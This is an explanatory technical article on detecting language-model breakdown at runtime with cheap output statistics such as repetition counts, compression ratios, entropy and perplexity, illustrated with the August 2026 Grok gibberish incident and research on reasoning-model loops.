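# Cheap output statistics as a runtime alarm for language model breakdown

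## What breaks down, and what a runtime alarm has to do

A large language model generates its answer one small piece of text at a time, and sometimes this process goes wrong. The model may repeat a sentence until it reaches its length limit, string together meaningless words, or switch out of the user's language into another. Behavioral breakdown is a state in which a model's output stops serving the task because generation itself has gone wrong. Degeneration is breakdown that a reader can see in the text, chiefly as repetition or incoherence. A runtime alarm is a program that checks for breakdown while the model is still producing output, or soon after. The alarms that need the least computation rely on output statistics, which are numbers computed from the text, or from the probabilities the model used to generate it, without running another model.

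On August 19, 2026, Grok Lite, a web version of xAI's chatbot Grok, began giving some users nonsensical replies. *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* (McKay, 2026), citing a TechCrunch report, describes one user who asked for a PDF and got a reply beginning "match it without and your they and two for planets". Another typed "balls" and received "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) adds that no similar reports came from Grok accounts on the social network X, and that for some users the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page. TechCrunch could not reproduce the fault.

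The official Grok account replied to one complaint that this was a "rare temporary generation glitch" and that the status page showed every Grok service running with no incidents. The American Bazaar treats the reply as a company statement. McKay treats it as the chatbot talking about itself, and compares that to asking a dog to do math. The claim about the status page therefore comes from an unreliable source, and neither outlet reports having checked the page. The claim is still plausible, because a typical status page tracks whether servers respond, and Grok's servers were responding. The OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists the episode as an incident that has since ended.

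Two weeks later, on September 3, Grok failed in the ordinary way. According to McNeal (2026), in *Is Grok not working for you?*, users saw the message "This model is unavailable", and complaints on the outage tracker Downdetector passed a thousand in under 90 minutes. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalog of failures in the software that serves language models, calls a failure loud if it triggers standard monitoring through a crash, a timeout or an error code. A silent failure returns HTTP 200, the web server code for success, and passes every health check even though the answer is useless. Grok's earlier word salad was silent in this sense, though obvious to anyone who read it. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures seem rare only because most operators cannot detect them. Its evidence is thin, with two silent entries and three loud ones, all of which engineers promptly investigated and fixed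 or mitigated, but the argument is sound without those counts.

Nobody seems to know how many responses break down in this way, but two studies sort the complaints into categories. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examines failures reported by users of open-source models. It classifies 225 of them (33.9%) as poor generated text, including 46 cases of repetition. *Ekka* (2026) covers 70 issues in which inference software, the programs that run a trained model, produced errors without crashing. One of its categories, "bogus output", includes nonsense, loops and gibberish. The largest category, at 43.8%, is accuracy regression, in which the text looks valid but the model scores worse on standard tests. A statistic that measures how the text looks would have little evidence of these failures.

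The same kind of hardware fault can cause either obvious breakdown or small errors in fluent text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) studies errors in the KV cache, the memory where a model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed. Flipping a high exponent bit, which enormously changes the size of the stored number, made the output collapse into repeated tokens unrelated to the prompt. A repetition count would catch that easily. Flipping a low-order bit left the text fluent and relevant, with small changes. In one example, the output said "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen" instead of "Hydrogen" or "Helium", and no reader would suspect a fault.

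### How a model produces text, and what a program can measure

Models work in tokens, short strings such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into the next-token distribution, the probabilities that the model assigns to every possible next token:

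p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and repeats the process. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2, and about 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 0.5. Since each drawn token becomes input for the next draw, a bad stretch of text can make the text after it bad too, which is part of why loops continue.

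The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. With the sign reversed it measures surprise, in units called nats. A token with probability 0.97 carries a surprise of 0.03 nats, and one with probability 0.01 carries 4.6. Entropy is the surprise to expect on average before the draw, and so measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Suppose only four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first contributes about 0.03 to the sum and each of the others about 0.046, so the entropy is about 0.17 nats and the next token is nearly certain. If instead 1,000 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, and the next token is very hard to predict.

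Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprise per token under a model. If the model assigns every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If it assigns every token a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are before a token is drawn, while perplexity measures how unlikely the drawn tokens were. The two usually rise and fall together, but a fault can make them diverge. If the software computes sound probabilities but picks the wrong tokens, the text will contain many tokens that the model rated as unlikely, and perplexity under those probabilities should jump. If the fault corrupts the scores used to compute the probabilities, the probabilities are wrong too, and nonsense can be rated as likely text. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes an outbreak of nonsense to the step where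 the model chooses tokens, and traces it to incorrect results from low-level code on certain GPU configurations. Either fault could fit that description. Operators therefore have some reason to keep a few measurements that do not depend on the model's own calculations.

The signals differ in what a program needs in order to compute them:

| Signal | Needs token probabilities? | What the program reads |
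| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy | Yes | The whole next-token distribution at each step |
| Log-probability, perplexity | Yes | The probability of each token that came out |
| Repetition | No | The text |
| Letter case | No | The text |
| Script | No | The text, and the script that the task calls for |
| Word frequency | No | The text, and a table of normal word counts |

A company that runs its own model can read the probabilities at every step. A customer who uses a model through a paid interface sees only what the provider returns, which may be the probabilities of the few most likely tokens or none. With none, the customer can use only the statistics in the text-only rows. A second model could score the finished text and supply a perplexity, but the customer would have to pay for that model, and the result would no longer count as an output statistic.

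### The failures to tell apart

A loop is a stretch of output that repeats the same block of text or the same reasoning step. Exact repetition is very easy for a program to detect, but a loop is harder to detect when the wording changes with each repetition.

Word salad, by contrast, can consist of ordinary words. The words in the Grok replies are nearly all common, lower-case and in the Latin alphabet, and they hardly repeat, so a check on capitals, script or repetition would have missed them. The words are in the wrong order, and to detect that, an alarm has to use token probabilities or some measure of which words normally appear together.

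Text in an unexpected script is easy to detect, but whether it is a fault depends on the request. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* classifies output in the wrong language as a failure to follow instructions, a group of 15 cases that also includes ignored formatting. Chinese characters are probably a fault in an answer to an English question, but they are expected in a translation into Chinese. A script check also misses a French answer to an English question, because both languages use the same alphabet.

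Agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps, can break down while still writing fluently. Each message is grammatical and sensible on its own, but the sequence no longer serves the task. This has happened in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. The evidence of such a breakdown may lie more in the pattern of actions than in any one piece of text.

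Harmful text that reads normally is the hardest case for these statistics, and it need not be a breakdown. In July 2025 the Grok team apologized for the chatbot's behavior and blamed an update that had brought back deprecated instructions, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Nothing in that account points to a fault in generation. The model was producing sentences from bad instructions, and there is no obvious reason for its entropy or repetition rate to have changed.

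The style of a model's output can also drift in ways that show only across many responses. Answers may grow longer, blunter or more emphatic, while each would pass inspection alone. Swearing is a recent example. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports Connor Frank's finding that "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves". Frank wrote a report on the subject for the testing company Vals. Counting swear words requires only the text, and on this evidence it might help to detect a stuck agent. But if newer models swear more in general, the normal count changes with each release. An operator who kept the old baseline, the range of a statistic measured on healthy output, would then get alarms caused by the change in style even when the model was working properly.

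### One response or the whole traffic

An alarm can apply to a single response or to everything that a service produces, and the two have different jobs.

A response-level alarm computes its statistics on the latest stretch of text as the tokens arrive. When a value leaves the baseline, the software can stop generation, try again, or pass the case to a person. In August, the Grok account advised users to start a fresh chat or regenerate, which is a manual version of the same retry. An alarm could have triggered that retry before the user saw much of the gibberish. But some users got more gibberish after refreshing, so a retry can fail too, and the software needs a limit after which it reports an error. The alarm has to work from little evidence, perhaps a few dozen tokens. It also needs lead time, the number of tokens or steps between the alarm and the failure or harm it warns of. If an agent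 is about to send a payment, an alarm that comes one step late can't prevent it.

To monitor traffic as a whole, the program pools a statistic over thousands of responses and compares it with the baseline using a change detector, a rule that signals when the distribution of a stream of numbers has shifted. The program can't fix responses that have already been sent, but it can alert an engineer or trigger a rollback to an earlier version of the software. Rollback is suitable when a recent change caused the problem, as with the July 2025 update to Grok and the three product changes to which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about its coding tool.

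Three measures describe how well either alarm works:

- The false-positive rate is the share of healthy cases on which the alarm sounds.
- Recall is the share of real failures on which it sounds.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

A statistic can reveal that a bug is garbling responses even if it is too imprecise to decide which individual responses to block. Suppose it flags every garbled response (100% recall) and 1% of healthy ones (a 1% false-positive rate), and a bug garbles one response in a hundred. Among 10,000 responses, the statistic flags 100 garbled ones and about 99 healthy ones, so its precision is about 50%. Software that blocked every flagged response would block about one good answer for each bad one. Without the bug, the same batch would produce about 100 flags, give or take 10 if the responses are independent. A jump to 199 is far outside that range,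 and an engineer could act on it without knowing which flagged responses were garbled.

Pooling can hide a fault that affects only part of a service. The August reports came from Grok Lite and not from X, so a count over all of Grok's traffic would have diluted a signal that separate counts for each product would have kept. Separate counts for each type of hardware and each model version help for the same reason. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) records a bug that degraded a small percentage of requests to one Claude model for a month, and credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults.

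## Repetition and loops

In a verbatim loop, the model repeats the same words. In a numerical loop, it repeats digits, such as the same group in a decimal expansion. In a reasoning loop, it repeats the same step in different words. For example, it tries a case, writes that the result may be wrong, and then tries the same case again.

Some loops fall between exact copying and rewording. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies Google's open Gemma 4 models, which often loop when a user asks for a long list of facts. One model, listing the 88 constellations, got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. The numbering stayed correct, so no two lines were identical. The paper calls this a "soft loop" and exact repetition a "tight loop".

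According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), Holtzman and colleagues brought the problem of repetition to wide attention in 2020 under the name "neural text degeneration". They showed that sampling at low temperature, or searching for the most probable text, tends to produce bland and repetitive output. In the same year, Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of repeated text during training. Looping then became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it came back with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

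### Why a loop keeps going

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, followed loops from start to finish, mainly in two open reasoning models with 14 and 8 billion parameters. A loop of sentences develops roughly like this:

1. The model reaches an impasse. It can't solve the problem but doesn't stop either, and more and more of its sentences begin with words such as "But" and "Wait". In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 healthy outputs, these words were densest just before the repetition began.
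2. The meaning starts to circle while the wording still varies. The authors sorted sentences into 200 groups according to the model's internal activations. The output was already cycling through the same few groups before any sentence came back word for word.
3. The text begins to repeat, and attention makes this worse. Attention is the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token has in the next prediction. In these models most of the weight goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once the recent text consists of copies, the prediction rests mostly on copies, and another copy becomes more likely.
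4. Entropy falls towards zero. The next token is now almost certain, and the model's internal state at each point in the loop is nearly the same as it was one copy earlier.

Numerical loops can start directly at the third step, without any doubt or circling, when a long division or a square root requires a long run of similar digits that fills the recent context.

Attention to recent copies rises as the loop goes on, but this correlation doesn't establish that the attention step causes the loop. The fall in entropy is a much simpler observation, and it appeared in both models.

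If the next token in a loop has a probability of 0.95, sampling from the full distribution still picks a different token about one time in twenty, which gives the model a chance to leave the loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) shows how common sampling settings remove that chance. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is the only one kept, so the software always picks it.

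If each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.95, the chance of completing one more copy under sampling from the full distribution is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. The chance of ten more copies is about 0.006. Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p sampling as a remedy for degenerate text, but with p = 0.9 it raises both chances to exactly 1.

Chen and Wang gave eleven open models sentences and short structured passages repeated up to 200 times, and computed whether each model could still leave the loop. With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, the models could not leave the loop at any point in the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model. With plain sampling, leaving the loop was still possible for every passage.

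In practice, plain sampling hardly helps. At a temperature of 0.6 with no cut-off, Qwen3-4B looped until it reached its length limit in 53 of 360 attempts at structured output such as tables and JSON, against 59 with its default settings. Sampling can still pick a token that breaks the loop, but the chance at each step is tiny. After 200 repetitions, the typical odds in favor of the next loop token ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to about 65 million to 1 in another.

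A verbatim loop that has repeated several times is unlikely to end by itself, so a detector can wait for a few more copies before raising an alarm. The model generates some extra tokens during the wait, but the detector is less likely to stop a passage that was only briefly repetitive.

### Why a stuck model repeats itself

A model that reaches an impasse could try another method or give up instead of looping. Pipis and colleagues trace the difference to what the model failed to learn in training. Their main evidence comes from distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from text that a larger "teacher" generated. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the student OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities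 exactly, it would loop no more often than the teacher.

The authors then built a toy problem in which they could see every choice. A model walks through a graph from a start point to a junction with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. In its training examples, the walker at the junction takes the right branch with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. The right branch is hard to identify, and a model that can't identify it spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Going back still has 0.3, so it becomes the most probable move, and greedy decoding chooses it again and again. A small model that the authors trained on such walks went back repeatedly in the same way and reached the goal in 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice of branch. They call the effect risk aversion. In a real chain of thought, the safe move might be to restate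 a fact or recheck a step.

Loops also appeared when nothing was hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the training walks chose among the five branches at random and tried again after a wrong one. The trained model correctly gave the branches nearly equal probabilities, but its small errors persisted, so the most probable branch was the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model went down that branch about 12 times on average.

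Pipis and colleagues treat the self-reinforcement that Duan and colleagues describe as a catalyst that deepens a loop with another cause. A very small share of looping training data can produce this self-reinforcement. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the trained model behaved normally at first, but once it had repeated the loop a few times, its probability of repeating it again rose towards 1.

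The two accounts mostly cover different stages, and they can both be right. The training account has the stronger evidence about what starts a loop. When a teacher continued a student's text from just before its final loop, it made progress, including under greedy decoding, so that text does not make every model loop. This is a single case, though, and the toy graph is very different from a real chain of thought.

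The papers also disagree on whether larger models loop less. Pipis and colleagues find that they do within a family, with looping rates under greedy decoding of 76% for a distilled Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one of 32 billion. Duan and colleagues find no significant relation between size and looping. In their data, the rate falls from 62% to 56% to 50% as the distilled Qwen models grow, but stays near 30% for the newer Qwen3 models at every size.

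An alarm that relied on counting words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" would miss most loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) lists the tokens at which loops began in an early version of one of the company's small models. The most common was " the", which began 11.4% of loops, while "Wait" began 2.6% and "Alternatively" 3.2%. These two words also often mark a useful change of approach, so the alarm would interrupt some good reasoning.

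### How often models loop

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems meant to provoke loops, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three of the tasks are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are puzzles that need careful bookkeeping, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers instruct the model to write out every step. An output counts as a numerical loop if the repeated digits exceed 500 tokens, and as a statement loop if whole sentences keep repeating.

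| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it (not a reasoning model) | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

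The closed models ran at their default settings, and the open ones ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens. The rate of looping depends heavily on the settings. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model looped on 92% of the problems at a temperature of 0.1 and on 19% at 1.0. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. The same model looped on 6.7% of AIME 2025 at a temperature of 0.6, and Claude and Gemini never looped on it.

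The counts of numerical loops may include some correct answers. One sample problem in the paper asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so the right answer ends in 700 zeros. The 500-token rule would count that answer as a loop for any model that treats each digit as a separate token. The authors write that no problem needs more than 500 digits, so this one may be an exception. But 31 of Claude's 33 looping answers are numerical, so a handful of such problems would noticeably change its looping rate.

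All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, but newer small models still loop. Liquid AI reports a rate of 22.9% for Qwen3.5-4B with greedy decoding, and 10.2% for the early version of its own model on hard math and coding prompts. For the Gemma 4 family, Lazaridis and colleagues found loops in 46 of 384 answers (12%) to list prompts held back for testing. In the worst case, one model looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the constellations.

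Recent evidence is much scarcer for closed models. In a bug report on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user reported that the model got stuck in endless checking in 3–5% of its answers to logic and coding problems. Comparable rates for the strongest closed models of late 2026 are hard to find. If the 2025 pattern holds, these models rarely loop on ordinary work, but a service with millions of users would still produce many loops.

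The rates also depend on what each study counts as a loop:

| Study | What counts as a loop |
| --- | --- |
| Duan and colleagues | Repeated digits that run past 500 tokens, or sentences that keep recurring |
| Pipis and colleagues | The same 30 tokens in a row, at least 20 times anywhere in the answer |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | A block of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times at the end of the answer, or at least four lines in a row with the same content |
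| Liquid AI | A section that repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters |
| Chen and Wang | A span of at least 4 tokens, at least five times in a row, covering at least 60 tokens |

A rule that needs three copies will find more loops than one that needs twenty, but it will also interrupt more healthy text. Lazaridis and colleagues tested their rule by having people judge 81 outputs without seeing which ones it had flagged. Its precision was 0.88 and its recall 0.82. They chose the outputs to include enough of each type, so the precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where loops are rarer.

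### Four ways to measure repetition

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so a trigram has three. Most repetition statistics come down to one of the following, which a program can compute on a window of recent output:

- N-gram coverage is the share of tokens in the window that lie inside an n-gram occurring there at least twice.
- Back-to-back repetition takes the longest stretch that consists of one block and its immediate copies, and divides its length by the length of the window.
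- The distinct n-gram ratio is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. With n = 1 it is the type-token ratio, the share of different words in a text.
- The compression ratio is R(x) = C(x) / |x|, where |x| is the size of the text in bytes and C(x) its size after compression with a standard program such as gzip. A low ratio means a repetitive text.

Suppose a model writes: "So the answer is 12. Wait, let me check again. Wait, let me check again. Wait, let me check again." If each word counts as one token and punctuation is ignored, the output has 20 tokens and 18 trigrams. The last 15 words lie inside repeated trigrams, so the coverage is 15/20, or 0.75. Those 15 words are a five-word block written three times in a row, so back-to-back repetition is also 0.75. Only 10 of the 18 trigrams are distinct, a ratio of 0.56.

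A healthy answer of the same length might be: "Each box holds 12 eggs, and we have 3 boxes. That makes 36 eggs. We sold 10, so 26 remain." No trigram occurs twice. Coverage and back-to-back repetition are both 0, and the distinct ratio is 1.

The size of a gzip file is a poor guide to repetition in passages this short, because every file carries at least 18 bytes of overhead. But the first step of gzip's compression can be done by hand. It replaces any stretch of three or more characters that has already appeared with a pointer to the earlier copy. This leaves 45 of the 98 characters in the looping passage, with a single pointer covering the rest, and 75 of the 90 characters in the healthy one.

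All four measures work on this pair, but they do worse when the healthy text repeats itself for a good reason. The next table adds two such texts, the first verse of "London Bridge Is Falling Down" and a four-line timetable that runs from "Monday open 9 to 5." to "Thursday open 9 to 5."

| Measure | Loop | Healthy answer | Nursery rhyme | Timetable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigram coverage | 0.75 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
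| Back-to-back repetition | 0.75 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Distinct trigrams | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Characters left by gzip's first step | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The rhyme and the timetable are more repetitive than the loop when measured by coverage or compression. Distinct trigrams separate them from the loop only slightly. Back-to-back repetition separates them much better, because the rhyme has only three copies of "falling down" in a row and each line of the timetable names a different day.

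A longer loop is easier to tell apart from normal text. If "Wait, let me check again" appeared a hundred times, back-to-back repetition would be 0.99, and gzip's first step would still keep only the same 45 characters out of 2,620. A detector therefore needs both a high ratio and a minimum length, and most of the rules above set a minimum length.

Measuring back-to-back repetition raises no false alarm on the timetable, because every line has a new day. It misses the loop in the constellation list for the same reason, since every line has a new number ("48. Volans; 49. Volans"). Lazaridis and colleagues remove list numbers before comparing lines. That catches the Volans list, but it would also flag a correct list in which four answers in a row happen to be "Yes".

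Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, found that model text keeps getting more compressible as it grows longer than about 20 sentences, while human text levels off. A fixed compression threshold would therefore be more likely to flag long answers than short ones, even if nothing was wrong with them. It is safer to compute the compression ratio on windows of equal size and compare it with a baseline for that size.

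In the same study, sequences of words drawn at random compressed less well than either human or model text, even when common words came up as often as they normally do. Compression could therefore also help detect word salad, which would have a ratio above the normal range. But the random sequences were 479 words long, and a two-line reply like the ones Grok gave in August would probably be too short to show the difference.

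### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Deployed loop detectors sometimes stop good answers. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, described one case in a forum bug report, *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*. The user had asked for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary, which is 128 bits long and contains 98 zeros in a row. Cursor's loop detector cut the answer off with the message that the model "got stuck in a repeating response pattern". A reply, apparently from Cursor's support staff, agreed that this looked like a false positive and suggested splitting the digits into groups or putting them in a code block. The user confirmed that a code block worked.

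A detector that is more lenient inside code blocks will probably miss loops there, and some models loop most in structured text. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured output and none of its prose, while Llama-3.1-8B looped in 16% of its structured output and 7% of its prose. *LoopGuard* (2026) uses a separate set of test prompts, also named LoopBench, in which models extract names from long transcripts into JSON. The loops there are usually duplicated fields or repeated fragments of JSON. A detector that parsed the structure could check whether whole records repeated with identical contents, and ignore the field names, which have to repeat.

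Correct repetition is harder to distinguish from a loop in arithmetic. The decimal expansion of 1/3 repeats the digit 3 forever, so if a user asks for 400 digits, 400 threes is the right answer. No statistic computed from the output alone can separate this from a numerical loop at the 400th digit. The difference is in the request, or in whether the model stops when it should. Duan and colleagues therefore set their threshold at 500 tokens, above the longest answer they meant to ask for. An operator could similarly set a higher limit for digits than for sentences.

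Ordinary mathematical reasoning is repetitive too, because the same expressions recur from line to line. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) reports n-gram coverage above 0.6 on correct answers to school math problems, and uses back-to-back repetition instead as its main measure of loops.

Some users want repetition, such as a hundred identical test records or the same line written fifty times. Chen and Wang tested such requests with two sampling methods that suppress repeated text, and the share of requests the models completed fell from above 90% to about 10%. An alarm that stopped generation because text repeated would fail these users in much the same way. Checking the prompt first would help, though a program that looks for words such as "repeat" will miss many of these requests.

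### Running on without repeating

A model can also fail to finish without repeating itself verbatim. The Gemini 3 Flash user describes a model that checks a number n, then n + 1, then n + 2, and never settles on an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues saw a related failure in the two larger Gemma 4 models, which generated thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing a fact they could not recall. They call this doom looping. Liquid AI uses nearly the same name for verbatim repetition, so figures for "doom loops" from different groups may refer to different failures.

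Pipis and colleagues give an example from a contest problem on divisibility. The model made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times. Each attempt was real reasoning, and the wording could differ between attempts. If it differed enough, back-to-back repetition would be close to zero. N-gram coverage might rise because the attempts use the same expressions, but it is also high in healthy mathematical text.

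This failure may be more common than verbatim looping in some uses. In the test by Ettifouri and colleagues, up to 49% of a small compressed model's wrong answers reached the length limit before the model finished, while text repeated back to back made up only about 2% of the text in the wrong answers.

The program can partly handle the counting case by replacing every number with the same placeholder before it compares strings. "Check 14" and "check 15" then become identical, and an endless series of checks turns into a verbatim loop. A normal table of measurements would also turn into one, so the program would have to combine this with a generous minimum length. For loops that rephrase everything, length is probably the most reliable text-only signal. An operator can record how many tokens normal answers to similar requests usually take and flag the ones that run far longer. This alarm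 comes late, and some hard problems need long answers, but it doesn't depend on the model using the same words twice.

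## Entropy, perplexity and token confidence

Repetition counts miss word salad made of ordinary words, so an alarm also needs a measure of how likely each word was. The model that wrote the text can provide this with the least extra computation, because the serving software only has to save a number or two per token from the probabilities it already has. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that exporting the entropy adds about 2.4% overhead to generation.

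A second model can also score a completed response. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a model often processes finished text three to five times faster than it generates text, because it can process all the tokens at once. Scoring every response with a model of the same size would therefore add roughly 20% to 33% to the compute used for generation. Scoring one response in a hundred would add well under 1%.

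When a model scores a long text it generated itself, the average surprise per token is almost always close to the average entropy of the distributions that produced the tokens. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) proved this in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, and their experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the result. The two numbers matched even though some of the longest samples were ungrammatical and repetitive, so a match is not evidence that the text is good.

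When a different model scores the text, the average surprise measures how closely the text resembles what that model would have written. Under Llama 3.1 8B, an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro both had an average surprise several standard deviations above what the model's entropy would predict, though neither text was broken. An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was several standard deviations below, because the model had memorized it. An operator who rescores text therefore needs a baseline for each pair of models, unless the scorer is a trusted copy of the model that wrote the text.

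### A sum that averages to zero

Since surprise and entropy match in a long text, it is tempting to treat a mismatch as a sign of trouble. A monitor built on this idea computes the following quantity at each token and keeps a running sum:

D = ln p(w) + H

Here p(w) is the probability of the sampled token, and H is the entropy of the distribution it was sampled from. D is positive if the token was less surprising than expected, and negative if it was more surprising.

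Ettifouri and colleagues show why this monitor can't detect a loop. The software draws token i with probability p_i, so the expected value of ln p(w) is Σ_i p_i ln p_i. By the definition of entropy, that is −H. Therefore:

E[D] = Σ_i p_i ln p_i + H = −H + H = 0

Suppose again that four tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.168 nats. Drawing the likely token gives D = +0.137, and drawing any other gives D = −4.437. The average is 0.97 × 0.137 − 0.03 × 4.437, which is zero.

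The derivation holds for any distribution, regardless of the text's content. The sum only measures whether the software sampled tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model assigned them, so a model stuck in a loop can pass the test perfectly.

The result requires that p and H come from the distribution the software sampled from, after the temperature and any cut-off such as top-p. Greedy decoding breaks this condition. It always picks the most probable token, which is never more surprising than average, so D is never negative and the sum drifts upward even in healthy text.

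Three invented traces, each 100 tokens long, show how the measurements behave:

- **Healthy prose.** Half the steps are easy, with one token at 0.9 and ten others at 0.01 each. The other half are open, with ten tokens at 0.1 each. The draws come out in exactly the expected proportions, so 5 of the 50 easy steps produce an unlikely token.
- **Loop.** At every step one token has a probability of 0.999 and one alternative has 0.001. The software draws the likely token every time, which would happen in about nine runs out of ten.
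- **Word salad.** At every step 1,000 tokens are equally likely.

| Trace | Average entropy (nats) | Average surprise (nats) | Perplexity | Sum of D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy prose | 1.43 | 1.43 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Loop | 0.008 | 0.001 | 1.001 | +0.7 |
| Word salad | 6.9 | 6.9 | 1,000 | 0 |

In real healthy text the draws would be less even, and the sum for this trace would typically be about 10 nats above or below zero. The loop's sum of +0.7 is well inside that range. Entropy and perplexity separate all three traces easily.

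Ettifouri and colleagues ran the monitor on synthetic token streams, 100 for each of several conditions. It raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and only 42% of the confident loops. A sum of random steps drifts, and checking it repeatedly against a limit designed for a single check makes it more likely to cross that limit by chance. The paper attributes the alarms on confident loops to the same effect.

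### Two limits, or a separate repetition signal

An alarm triggered only by high entropy would catch the word salad but miss the loop, so it needs both a lower and an upper limit. Arora, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding*, measured such limits for GPT-2-era models. They ran GPT-2 XL over Wikipedia articles and averaged the entropy over the last few tokens, because the raw values fluctuate. The average stayed near 2.9 nats throughout, and most of the values fell within a band about 2 nats wide.

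The researchers then had the model write its own continuations. With greedy decoding, which tends to loop, entropy was below the band at 39% of steps. At a temperature of 1.2, which tends to produce incoherent text, it was above the band at 38% of steps. But human text was also outside the band 13.6% of the time, so a single crossing is weak evidence of breakdown. The paper's proposed decoding method intervenes on low entropy only after several low steps in a row.

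These limits don't carry over from one model or task to another. The typical entropy ranged from 2.6 to 3.9 nats across five combinations of model and text. The healthy trace in the table has an entropy of 1.43 nats, which would be below the Wikipedia band.

The lower limit is harder to set, because models predict some good text with near certainty. In the *Alice in Wonderland* excerpt, Llama's average entropy was 0.11 bits, or about 0.08 nats. A model that recites a famous passage or copies code from the prompt could therefore have entropy much like that of a model stuck in a loop. A repetition count would distinguish the two in most cases, since the recited or copied text doesn't keep repeating.

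Ettifouri and colleagues combine the two kinds of signal in one alarm score between 0 and 1:

a = min(1, 0.7r + 0.3u)

Here r is the n-gram coverage of the recent text, and u measures whether entropy has jumped above its recent level. In a loop, u is near zero but r approaches 1, so the score rises to about 0.7. On the synthetic streams, a detector using this score caught every loop and raised no alarm on healthy text. Real text is messier than these streams, which were built to isolate the mechanism.

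The weights also prevent word salad with little repetition from ever triggering the alarm. The detector accumulates evidence only while the score is above a baseline, which Ettifouri and colleagues set at 0.41 for a test on school math problems, and uncertainty alone can add at most 0.3. They wanted the detector to ignore text that was merely uncertain. An operator who also wants to catch word salad needs a separate upper limit on entropy or a larger weight on u.

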